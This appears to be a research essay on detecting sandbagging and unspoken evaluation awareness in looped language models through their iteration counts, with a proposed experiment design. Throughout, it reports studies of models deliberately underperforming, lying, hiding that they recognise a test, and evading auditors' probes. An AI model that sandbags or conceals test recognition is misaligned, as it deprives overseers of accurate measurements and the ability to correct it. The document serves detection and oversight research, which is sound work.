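A low rate of harmful answers can also mislead without a matching test on harmless requests. At two iterations, the smaller DPO model gave 2.7% harmful answers under attack, but it also refused 63.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 1.6% at four iterations. An operator who halved the iterations would see a model that seemed far more cautious, though its weights had not changed and there was no reason to think it had deliberated.

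Training can narrow these differences. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on refusals in two ways, applying the loss either to the last iteration or to one chosen at random for each example. Over three training runs, the refusal gap at a single iteration averaged 0.066 with the first method and 0.430 with the second. Training on the last iteration made the shallow model safe mainly by making it refuse about 90% of harmless prompts.

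Training at several depths doesn't always help, though. When Wang and colleagues averaged DPO's loss over all four depths, the result was slightly worse than ordinary DPO. SafeBridge gives the second, third and fourth iterations their own small sets of adjustable parameters, passes the second iteration's state directly to later ones, and uses labels for whether each training answer is safe. It cut the average attack success rate from 21.1% under DPO to 4.6% in the smaller model, and from 44.9% to 9.9% in the larger. But the smaller model's behaviour still depended on depth, since it refused 51.6% of XSTest's safe prompts at two iterations and 6.0% at four.

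Azizi and colleagues recommend that developers report safety as a curve over depth. Even the full curve may not be enough for a model with early exits, because the model stops at different iterations for different tokens in the same reply. Ouro-1.4B refused far more selectively under its exit rule than one would expect from its fixed-depth results. A tester should therefore also run the safety test under the exit rule and threshold that the operator will use.

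### From harmful requests to test recognition

Harmful requests are an imperfect stand-in for test recognition. Developers train models on many examples of refusal, often formulaic, so a model may need no extra iterations to refuse a familiar kind of request. It is less likely to have such a practised response to a test. To recognise one, it might have to combine several weak clues scattered through a long prompt, which could take more iterations than recognising a request for a weapon. The null result on harmful prompts therefore doesn't rule out a change in iteration count when a model recognises a test.

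Some of the result carries over to test recognition. The gate's training took no more account of tests than of harm. In Azizi and colleagues' experiment, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at full depth refused 87% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, yet the average exit count barely differed between them. Recognising a test is unlikely to change that average more if the model then answers much as it would have anyway. Testers therefore have little reason to expect the average gate count on whole prompts to show whether a model has recognised a test.

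The case against other measures is much weaker. The exit-count experiment did not cover Huginn's convergence rule or record decision iterations. Simple readouts and trained gates differed enough in the tests by Popescu and colleagues that a null result for the gate doesn't automatically apply to other measures. The one hint that harmfulness might affect these measures is that Huginn settled slowly at a few points in the unsafe question that Geiping and colleagues plotted. A single example can't show that harmfulness was the cause, but an average over the whole prompt could easily have hidden that pattern.

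## Whether recognising a test or underperforming on purpose takes more iterations

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that measures how long a recurrent-depth model runs, or when it settles, while it recognises a test or underperforms on purpose. The searches did not cover forums, news or the wider web, so someone may have made an informal measurement. The nearest published work is by Olszowiec and colleagues, who recorded every iteration of eight looped models on maths, reading questions, and harmful and harmless requests. They did not include test cues or give the models a reason to fail. Any prediction about iteration counts therefore has to be based on ordinary models.

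The missing experiment would probably need little data or compute. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) trained ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to fail science questions unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning took 240 questions, and every run used the same type of 48 GB graphics card. A researcher could train the smaller Ouro model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the same way and compare its decision iterations with and without the password.

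### Four ways to fail on purpose

Models can sandbag through quite different computations. A model may work out the answer, note that a high score would have bad consequences, and give a different answer, which takes more work than answering honestly. The extra work has to fit into the iterations only if the model doesn't write out its reasoning. If it does, the work is spread over many tokens, each of which may need only the usual number of iterations, and the answer token repeats a choice already in the text.

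Training can also teach a model to give a wrong answer directly when a trigger appears in the prompt. After enough training, this could take no more iterations than answering correctly. The iteration count is harder to predict for a model trained to imitate a weaker one. It might find the right answer and then judge whether the weaker model would have missed it, which would take more iterations, or it might stop using its better methods altogether. A model could also follow a simple rule, such as mostly choosing option E, without solving the question.

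| Route | Decision iteration of the answer token | Realized steps over the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written out | Normal or earlier | More, because the reply is longer |
| Reasoning, kept out of the text | Later | Possibly more |
| Trained policy | No change | No change |
| Imitating a weaker model | Unclear | Unclear |
| Favouring an answer position | Earlier, unless the favoured positions are nearly tied | Fewer or no change |

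These predictions assume that nobody has trained the model to make its iteration counts look ordinary. They also hold only for the measures in the table, because Wu and colleagues found that a halting head can predict far fewer iterations than the model runs for a token.

### Reasoning that appears in the text

*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports experiments in which nearly all of the sandbagging relied on written reasoning. The models worked in a simulated file system containing questions and a documentation file, which warned that a score above 50% would trigger unlearning (training that removes a capability). A simple handwritten warning barely changed the scores. Chaudhary then had another model rewrite the warning for up to ten rounds to make it more persuasive. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 97.8% to 4.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell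 from 98.2% to 8.3%.

Chaudhary collected 2,419 cases where these two models answered wrongly under the rewritten warning but correctly under harmless documentation, then replaced the reasoning in each wrong answer with the same model's reasoning under the harmless documentation. In 2,402 cases (99.3%), the original reasoning contained signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the correct answer.

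The replacement was almost certain to work, because reasoning from the harmless condition usually contains the solution. The result shows that the answer follows the reasoning text, but it is weaker evidence that the model made the whole decision in that text. According to the abstract, models sandbagged when their reasoning showed no trace of test recognition. In the paper's breakdown, only about three of the 2,419 answers showed no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning.

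Written reasoning can reveal much less when the prompt doesn't argue for deception. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to correct a manager who praises them for a teammate's work. Another model read the reasoning up to just before the decision and predicted the choice. It was right about 97% of the time when the first model recommended honesty, but only about 53% of the time, close to chance, when it recommended deception. Chaudhary's warnings gave the models an argument for failing that they could repeat, and the classifier read the reasoning to the end. Both differences would make sandbagging easier to spot.

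A tester has little need for iteration counts when the model writes down its plan, unless its answer contradicts the plan. On 78% of the MMLU questions it could otherwise answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it intended to sandbag but submitted the correct answer. In one case, it wrote that it would choose option B but submitted A, which was correct. This kind of mismatch occurred on only about 4% to 8% of arithmetic questions.

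At such an answer token, the text favours one letter and the model's knowledge favours another. In a looped model, the leading letter might change between iterations, resulting in a late decision. If so, a late decision iteration might be more common in failed attempts to sandbag than in successful ones, and a tester who checked only wrong answers would miss most cases.

### Policies built in by training

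*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes models that did not need to reason about failing. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models for a blue team to examine. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test.

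After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too.

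The red team had trained the policy directly into the models, which Taylor and colleagues say rules out detecting it through the chain of thought. They chose this design with future systems in mind and say it is probably too cautious for current ones. The final game included only five models, so its scores do not establish a general detection rate.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) later had some success with the same models, using small add-on sets of weights that train a model to report behaviours it has learned. With an adapter, the institute's models reported sandbagging more often than any non-sandbagging model did. The information is therefore at least partly available inside them, but the result doesn't show how much computation the sandbagging policy takes.

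To look more closely at that computation, Tan and colleagues built 48 model organisms, which are models made to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. Some followed an instruction to fail, and some had a password lock like the one in the auditing games. Others learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained an evaluation cue. The team varied the cue's wording in training and tested the models with a cue they had never seen.

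To find where the policy acts, Tan and colleagues compared each model's hidden states when it was sandbagging and when it was honest. The average difference at each layer gives a direction. Then, while the model was sandbagging, they reset the hidden state's position along that direction to its honest value at one layer. This edit restored most of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

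The edit worked only at certain depths. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because early layers write the intention to sandbag, and a later layer reads it and sets the answer. On this account, an edit made before the last write is overwritten, and one made after the answer is set is too late to change it. In one Llama-3-8B model, the writing peaked at layer 15 of 32 and the answer formed near layer 22. Both steps fit into the layers the model already runs, so a trained sandbagging policy need not add depth.

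Some locks didn't fit this pattern. In one Qwen model that responded to an evaluation cue, writing continued to layer 26 of 28, although the answer had begun to form near layer 24. A looped model that behaved this way might change its answer late. The team also retrained some password locks so that many layers rewrote the whole hidden state at once, after which no single-layer edit unlocked them.

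### Imitating a weaker model

The red team made its sandbagging models harder to detect by training them on a weaker model's outputs instead of on outputs from a model told to underperform. Training them to match the weaker model's full probabilities, not just its chosen tokens, also helped them evade the blue team's tests.

A model that copies a weaker model's probabilities will match its final predictions, but it may compute them differently. The weaker model is presumably less sure of its answers, so a good imitation would give several options similar scores. Since near-ties tend to produce late decision iterations, the imitator might settle late without finding the right answer. It might equally settle at the same iteration as an honest weaker model, in which case the count would make the deception more convincing.

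In the game, deception probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also reacted to harmless habits in benign models, such as double negatives. Iteration counts would probably have the same weakness, since unusual phrasing makes tokens harder to predict.

### Favouring an answer position

An instruction to sandbag may lead a small model to favour certain answer letters regardless of the options' content. Cacioli (2026) gave three models 2,000 questions with ten options each in a preregistered study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. Each model answered both honestly and under an instruction to sandbag, with the options in their original order and in a rotated order.

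Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while the other two models lost less than three percentage points. When it sandbagged, it chose E 51.2% of the time, F 17.2% and G 12.1%. Rotating the answer options put different content at every letter, but the shares hardly changed (49.9%, 17.5% and 12.8%).

Llama followed the rule less consistently on individual questions, choosing the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3% of them. This was below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirming a position rule, so the preregistered result was ambiguous. The evidence that Llama favoured E, F and G therefore depends on the overall distribution of its answers.

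Llama also seems to have kept processing the options. With the options rotated, it chose E 49.9% of the time overall and 72.1% of the time when E was correct. E was correct for about a tenth of the questions, so Llama chose it about 47% of the time when E was wrong. A model that ignored the content would have chosen E equally often in both cases. Llama may have favoured a position in addition to its usual processing, in which case a looped model doing the same would save no iterations.

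The choice could even settle late. When Cacioli sampled five sandbagged answers per question with some randomness, the most common answer made up only 47.4% of the five on average. If E, F and G often have similar probabilities, small late changes can decide which one the model picks. Cacioli ran this check only on sandbagged answers, so it doesn't show whether sandbagging made the choice less certain than usual.

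A tester could detect this kind of sandbagging from the answer letters, as Cacioli proposes, without access to the model's internals. But the finding comes from one small model given one explicit instruction, and a more capable model might choose plausible wrong answers instead.

### Where lies form in a network

If lies formed in later layers of an ordinary network than truths did, a looped model might need more iterations to produce lies. The closest comparison is *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which models judged factual statements as true or false under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements was 97% under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

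The team trained probes to predict the model's answer from its hidden state after each layer. The probes did best near layer 14 of 32, whichever instruction the model had received. On simple statements about cities, honest and deceptive runs differed most internally around layers 10 to 15. False answers became readable at about the same depth as true ones, which is evidence against the idea that a model needs more iterations to decide on a false answer. But the comparison is rough, because a probe's average accuracy doesn't show when the model settles on an answer to a particular statement.

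Long and colleagues also suggest that the later layers change which word ranks first while leaving the factual information intact, though they acknowledge that their probes can't show causation. If they are right, a tester who decoded a looped model after every iteration would see the true answer rank first until the false one replaced it, so the decision iteration would come later for lies than for truthful answers.

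A model may do much of the preparation for a lie before the answer token. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. They decoded its hidden states at the template tokens, the fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply, and found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" there.

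To test whether the model used this preparation, Huan and colleagues switched off parts of the network and measured how well the model still lied, averaging across 200 examples. Switching off the small networks at the template tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. The template tokens received information about the subject of the question at about layer 10 and the instruction to lie at layers 11 to 12. The last position before the reply received the result at about layer 13. Truth-telling did not rely on these tokens in the same way.

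Logging iterations on the template tokens as well as the answer may not reveal that a model is preparing a lie if the count comes from a gate like Ouro's. Template tokens always come in the same order, so they are easy to predict, and the gate would probably stop early on them whether or not the model was preparing a lie. Decoding the states at those positions looks more promising than counting iterations there.

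*Rift* (2026) provides other evidence that lying takes extra work, based on the rank of the internal states rather than depth. Rank is roughly the number of independent directions those states span. In both models tested, it was higher for lies than for truths, and higher still when the prompt told the model to make the lie sound natural. The authors consider this consistent with extra internal work, but caution that the concealment prompt was longer and that rank can rise with length. An ordinary model runs the same number of layers for a lie as for a truth, so any extra work took place within a fixed depth. A looped model might also fit such work into its usual number of iterations.

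### Converting layers into iterations

Testers can't work out which iteration to watch from a layer number alone, even a precise one. In the Llama-3-8B model, the intention to sandbag peaked at layer 15 and the answer formed near layer 22. If the timing depends on the number of layers run, both events would fall in the first iteration of the larger Ouro model, which runs 48 layers per iteration. In Huginn, which has two entry layers and a repeated four-layer block, they would fall in about the fourth and fifth iterations.

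If the share of total depth matters instead, the events come 47% and 69% of the way through. They would then fall in the second and third of Ouro's four iterations, and in about the fifteenth and twenty-second of Huginn's 32. The same finding therefore predicts that Huginn would choose its answer at either the fifth iteration or about the twenty-second, depending on which measure matters.

Both conversions may be wrong. Looped models seem to repeat similar stages of processing in every iteration, so the block might write the intention and form the answer each time. The order of these events is more likely to carry over than their position, because the model has to register a reason to fail before it can act on it.

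### How easily deceptive answers change

Deceptive answers may be less stable than honest ones, which could make them settle later. Yuan and colleagues tested the stability of answers to their moral dilemmas by rewording the question, sampling new reasoning, and adding random noise to the hidden states. All three changes flipped deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. Longer reasoning also tended to make the models more honest.

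Some of this difference may come from base rates. The models preferred honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered without reasoning, so a fresh attempt was more likely to be honest whatever the first answer had been. But when Yuan and colleagues sampled equal numbers of cases in which reasoning had changed the answer towards honesty and towards deception, stretches of reasoning that favoured deception were still shorter than those that favoured honesty.

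If iterations work like sentences of reasoning, a model might favour a deceptive answer in early iterations and switch to an honest one later. The late change would then appear in honest replies. However, the models in this study were recommending an action in a dilemma and had not been trained to fail a test. A trained policy of failing tests could be far more stable.

The noise test would also need changes to work on a looped model. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise where the state enters the loop. Noise four times the size of that state made carry loops produce broken or unrelated text, but noise 50 times its size barely affected re-read loops. In a model like Huginn, the effect of noise added at the start would fade before it could show whether an answer was fragile, so a tester would have to add noise in later iterations.

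### Recognising the test

A model may recognise a test more often than it mentions one. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. If recognition takes extra iterations, the iteration count could help show when a model has recognised a test without saying so. But recognition may take no extra iterations if a probe can detect it early in the network.

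Studies differ on the depth at which probes best separate test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes did this best at early to middle depth in five of six models, and only in the earliest layers of the other. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared 11 models and found that the best layer could be almost anywhere. In Qwen 2.5, it was 96% to 97% of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2% to 3% of the way through those with 14 and 32 billion.

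The very early signals probably aren't recognition in any useful sense. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers, so the probe's best layer was the first, and Manek took the hidden state before that layer's attention step. Each token's state then contains only the token itself, so the probe could respond to which words appeared in the prompt but not to how they fitted together.

Format is another shortcut for identifying tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes labelled more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when the prompts were laid out like benchmark questions. Training on pairs that separated format from purpose corrected this. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar weakness when they asked models to classify conversations. Gemma-2-9B's AUC fell from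 0.676 to 0.508, or roughly chance, once format no longer indicated the answer. Their probes, however, still scored above 0.98 after rewording that pushed the models' own classifications below chance.

The newest probe test uses a model organism because nobody otherwise knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it took the prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The model added the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions and 14.8% of ordinary user chats. When the prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts.

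Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from hidden states recorded before it appeared. The best of ten probes reached a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.794 on ordinary chats but close to chance on two sets designed to study test recognition. A method that translates hidden states into words reached a median AUC of 0.717. Both methods did best just before the model began reasoning.

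That timing suggests the model had largely classified the prompt by the time it finished reading it. A looped model that did the same would not need extra iterations on its answer tokens, so a tester would have to look at the end of the prompt instead. But the organism mostly responds to exam-style questions. Its use of the sign correlated positively with the original model's remarks about test-like wording and slightly negatively with remarks about the purpose of a request.

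Donnelly and colleagues also included two sets of tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools. To recognise these as tests, it would more often have to combine scattered clues than notice an exam format. The organism almost never produced its sign on them, even when the prompt stated that it was under evaluation, which the researchers attribute to how little the tasks resemble its training data. Without the sign, the organism provides no usable labels for the kind of test where extra iterations seem most likely.

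## How to set a baseline for iteration use

An iteration count means little without a baseline, which is the number of iterations the same model uses on the same task when nothing suggests a test. The baseline has to come from the same checkpoint, because training shapes the counts. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's gate with a uniform prior, and a prior that favours early stops would probably have given lower counts on identical text. Ouro and Huginn both have open weights, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could measure a baseline on either.

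### Fixing the settings

The tester first chooses one set of weights, an iteration cap and an exit rule, and keeps them fixed for the whole experiment. These measurements by Wu and colleagues show that several less obvious settings also need to stay fixed.

| Setting | What happened when it changed |
|---|---|
| Exit threshold | Ouro-2.6B averaged 2.44 iterations per token under a 5% rule and 3.998 under a 90% rule |
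| Batch size | Under the 5% rule, a pass over 32 tokens ran 3.61 iterations, although the average token needed 2.44 |
| Stored keys and values of stopped tokens | A 370-million-parameter model beat its headless rival by 0.020 bits per byte with reused entries and lost by 0.035 with missing ones |
| Type of graphics card | The loss of the same weights moved by up to 0.0045 bits per byte |

The last row is a reason to run both conditions of the experiment on the same machine in the same session, alternating between them.

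An exit rule can also lower a model's score, and in a capability test, a tester who compares that score with one at full depth could mistake the drop for sandbagging. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites an informal, non-peer-reviewed evaluation on GitHub in which Ouro-1.4B lost 7.35 percentage points on GSM8K at a gate setting that ran about 55% of the iterations.

For a baseline, the tester should generate one token at a time, with one sequence in the batch, so that each logged iteration count reflects only the iterations that token needed. Faster sampling methods can break this link. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (Geiping, Yang and Su, 2025) describes a sampler that runs Huginn up to five times faster by drafting later tokens before earlier ones have finished. Its adaptive exit rule freezes a token only when the states of that token and all unfinished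 tokens before it have nearly stopped changing. A token can therefore keep iterating after its own state has settled, because an earlier token's state is still changing.

This is slow but practical for small models. Olszowiec and colleagues had to run prompts one at a time because of how some of their models store keys and values. Their whole study of eight models took about 500 hours on H100 GPUs, but most of that time went into noise experiments, which a baseline doesn't need.

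### Recording the runs

The tester should run every prompt twice. In one run, every token goes to the iteration cap, and after each iteration the tester logs the halting probability, the leading candidate, its margin over the runner-up, and the distance the hidden state has moved. From this record the tester can work out the decision iteration and where the gate would have stopped under any threshold. The other run uses the operator's real exit rule, which gives the realized steps and shows whether stopping early changes the text. Olszowiec and colleagues made only full-depth runs, and they point out that such runs can't reveal errors that early stopping causes in later tokens.

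Huginn starts each token from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different iteration counts, and a baseline requires repeated runs. Logan avoided this in his allocation experiments by starting from a state of zeros, which made each token's exit reproducible. His model's loss changed by only 0.013 nats, and part of that came from using a different number of test passages. But Huginn doesn't usually start from zeros, so it is safer to use several random starts per prompt, with the same starts in both conditions so that much of the randomness cancels out. Ouro starts from the prompt itself, so it shouldn't need repeated runs with greedy decoding.

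The tester can use the same runs to check the equipment. In these models, information flows only from left to right, so a cue near the end of a prompt can't affect the tokens before it. If the random starts match, those tokens should have identical iteration counts in both conditions. Any difference comes from the software or the hardware, and the tester can use its size to judge how large a difference after the cue must be to deserve attention.

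### Writing the matched prompts

The simplest pair of prompts has the same task and differs in one sentence, which states either that the reply will count towards a benchmark score or that a colleague needs it for a meeting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 16 pairs of roughly this kind, matched in style, length and topic, to build its probe.

A tester can announce a test in many ways, and the choice of wording can reverse a result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six sentences that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired them in all 36 ways around the same task text. For each pair, he built a probe direction from the difference in hidden states and scored how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones. He then tested whether the score rose with model size across four Qwen models.

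For one test sentence, changing only the ordinary-use sentence moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. Noël also estimated how reliably the method ranks models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.018 with a single combination. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

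These figures describe probes in four small models and don't transfer to iteration counts. The choice of wording still matters for a test of halting, which needs the same kind of cue. Using a single cue with 200 tasks would measure the effect of that cue only. Crossing six test cues with six neutral ones, with six tasks for each combination, gives 216 pairs and shows whether the difference holds when the wording changes.

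### Other explanations for a difference

Using the same task in both conditions controls for difficulty if the replies are similar, but a model that expects a grade might write a longer solution. The tester can therefore add a run in which the model processes the same fixed reply after each prompt, and compare the iteration counts token by token. This run should supplement free generation, not replace it, because it measures how the model processes a given reply, not how it generates one. When Azizi and colleagues compared depths, they instead cut all the answers to each prompt to the length of the shortest one.

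Prompt length is easier to control. Both cues should have the same number of tokens, so that the task starts at the same position. Datasets of test questions and ordinary requests can differ a lot in length. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, the benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the user chats 113, before the researcher sampled the chats to match the benchmark's length distribution.

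Rare words are hard to predict and may take more iterations wherever they appear. "Benchmark" is less common in everyday English than "meeting", so a cue about testing might raise the count just because its words are rarer. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) measures word frequency in two ways, from general English and from a model-specific estimate. The second is more useful here, because a word that most people seldom use may be common in a model's training data. The tester can choose neutral cues with equally rare words, or estimate the effect of frequency and subtract it.

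The best control for answer format is to vary format and purpose separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses four sets of prompts: benchmark questions, user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, and conversational test items. If iteration counts rise for everything that looks like an exam question, including the rewritten requests, format explains the rise. Layout seems to matter more than tone, since rewriting requests in formal academic prose had almost no effect on the paper's probes.

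Someone should also read the rewritten prompts. The model that rewrote them sometimes left in material, such as a filled-in answer, that hid much of the format effect. The probe labelled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before the researcher removed this material, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

A model can also run for more iterations because its next-token prediction is uncertain, which can be measured by the prediction's entropy. *LoopRPT* (2026), a training method for looped models, uses the entropy of a teacher model's predictions to pick out hard tokens. A tester could similarly group tokens by entropy and compare iteration counts only within each group.

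The entropy used for matching has to come from the neutral condition or from a separate model. If sandbagging makes a model hesitate between the right answer and a wrong one, its entropy under the test cue is part of the effect under study. Matching on it would remove the difference the tester is looking for.

If a test cue makes a model refuse more often, its average iteration count may fall simply because refusals use stock phrases. Choosing tasks that the model has no reason to refuse, such as science questions, helps avoid this. If refusals still occur, the tester should analyse those pairs separately and report their number, since dropping them without saying so could hide a real change in behaviour.

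A model may also respond to the cue's words about testing without concluding that anyone is testing it. The tester therefore needs prompts that use the same words without suggesting that the model is being tested, such as a request to schedule a benchmark test for a new printer. Another useful control is a denial. "This is an evaluation" and "This is not an evaluation" share nearly all their words, so if the count rises equally for both, the model is probably responding to vocabulary. This control is less reliable for a capable model, which might find the denial suspicious.

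### Models with known behaviour

A matched comparison can still miss a difference if the measure is insensitive. The tester therefore needs a positive control, a model organism known to sandbag when the cue is present. If the cue doesn't change the iteration counts in that model, unchanged counts in another model are not evidence that it isn't sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues set usable standards for such models in their auditing game. When a sandbagger gained ten points with its password, the gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions under McNemar's test, which considers only the questions the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. A model that improved on 20 questions and got worse on ten would gain ten points but fail the test. The password also couldn't contain any help with the task. Benign models could score at most five points below the model they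 came from.

All of the game's models came from Llama-3.3-70B, which has no loop, so a tester would have to train new recurrent-depth models. A model that fails whenever it sees an evaluation cue, like some of those that Tan and colleagues built, suits this experiment better than a password-locked model. The tester would also need more than one model, because some ways of sandbagging may raise the iteration count and others may lower it.

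The negative control is an honest copy of the same model. It should receive the same amount of extra training on the same cues, but with correct answers, because training can shift the counts. The tester then compares how much the test cue changes each model's count. If the cue raises the sandbagger's count by 0.30 iterations and the honest copy's by 0.25, most of the sandbagger's rise is a response to the cue, and only 0.05 could be due to sandbagging.

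It would also make sense to give some honest copies harmless oddities, like the double negatives that misled the blue team's probes in the auditing game. Testers could also use the game's demanding standard for an outright win, which required the blue team to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, with evidence a referee could follow. A tester could fix a rule for iteration counts in advance and have a second team apply it without knowing which model is which.

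Detection that works on model organisms might still fail on models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than such models. Password-locked models could also be easier to detect.

### Reading a four-step scale

With a cap of four iterations, some exit thresholds leave the average count almost no room to rise. Ouro-2.6B averages 3.998 iterations under the 90% rule, so no cue could raise the average by more than 0.002. Under the 5% rule, it could rise by about 1.56. If the operator's threshold is strict, the tester should compare the halting probabilities, which can change even when the stopping point doesn't.

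Different patterns of iteration use can also produce the same mean. A rise of 0.1 in the mean might come from one token in ten running one more iteration, or from one token in thirty running four iterations instead of one. The tester should therefore report the share of tokens at each count as well as the mean.

A long reply makes this problem worse. If a model settles its strategy at two tokens of a 200-token reply, and each of those tokens takes two extra iterations, the reply's mean iteration count rises by only 0.02. To avoid losing such an effect, the tester can choose a few positions to measure in advance, such as the end of the prompt, the template tokens before the reply, and the answer letter.

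Searching all 200 positions for the largest change would create the opposite problem. At a 5% significance level, about ten positions would look significant even if the cue had no effect. The tester could use half of the prompts to find promising positions and the other half to check them.

### How many prompt pairs the test needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that people who design language-model tests calculate in advance how many questions they need. For paired data, a standard approximation is

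n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / d²,

where n is the number of pairs, d is the smallest mean difference worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired prompts. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, z₂ is 0.84.

Suppose d is 0.1 iterations and s is 0.5. Then n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 pairs. The value of s is assumed here, and a tester would estimate it from a small pilot. Halving d would quadruple the number of pairs.

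| Mean difference (iterations) | Pairs needed if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 196 |
| 0.058 | 583 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 |

The third row is the largest gap that Azizi and colleagues found between harmful and harmless prompts. The last row is the two-token example above, which shows why choosing positions in advance can be better than collecting more prompts.

Pairing requires many fewer prompts when the two counts tend to rise and fall together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it generally for this reason. If each condition has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is also 0.5, and 196 pairs are enough. Without pairing, the tester would need about 392 prompts in each condition.

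*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in this calculation. People take the formula for a single condition and reduce its result to allow for the correlation, which gives half the correct number of pairs. Here they would collect 98 pairs, and the chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80% to about 51%.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. If 0.15 of a total variance of 0.25 comes from the prompts and 0.10 from random starts, averaging five runs per prompt would cut the total to 0.17 and the number of pairs required to about 133, but it would take 665 runs per condition instead of 196. Adding prompts is a more efficient use of runs unless good prompts are scarce.

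The sample size in this calculation is the number of pairs. With 200-token replies, 196 pairs contain 39,200 token comparisons, but these are not independent. For example, Geiping and colleagues warn that in Huginn's parallel sampler, freezing one unfinished token can slow the convergence of the tokens after it. The tester should first reduce each reply to one number, such as the iteration count at the answer letter, and then compare the pairs. Pairs that share a cue are not fully independent either, so 196 pairs built from two or three cues provide less evidence than 196 independent pairs would.

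### How often an alarm would be right

A reliable average difference doesn't make a good detector for individual answers, especially if sandbagging is rare. Imagine that a model sandbags on 1% of its answers, and that a detector based on iteration counts catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of honest answers. Among 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagged (100) | 80 | 20 |
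| Honest (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are correct. The detector would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of honest answers for half of its alarms to be correct.

A four-step gate may not allow a false-alarm rate as low as 5%. In Wu and colleagues' sample of ordinary text, Ouro-2.6B ran 12.1% of tokens for all four iterations under the 5% rule. An alarm that goes off at the fourth iteration would flag about 12% of such tokens, and one that goes off at the third would flag about half. If honest answer tokens behaved the same way and the fourth-iteration alarm caught 80% of sandbagged answers, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

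The original detector's alarms are more reliable when sandbagging is common. If the model sandbagged on 10% of answers, 64% of the alarms would be correct. It is also easier to tell whether the model sandbags at all than to identify which answers it sandbagged on. The detector would raise about 25 alarms in 500 honest answers, and about 212 if the model sandbagged on half of them. But if the model sandbagged on only 1%, the total would be about 29, within the ordinary variation around 25.

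Running a different test on each flagged answer also helps. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 72% of the answers flagged by both would be sandbagged. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an unusual but honest sentence could easily set off both tests.

### Why response time is a poor substitute

Someone without access to the iteration counts might try to infer them from the model's response time. Batching removes most of that information, because each pass lasts until the slowest token in the batch stops, and that token may come from another user's request.

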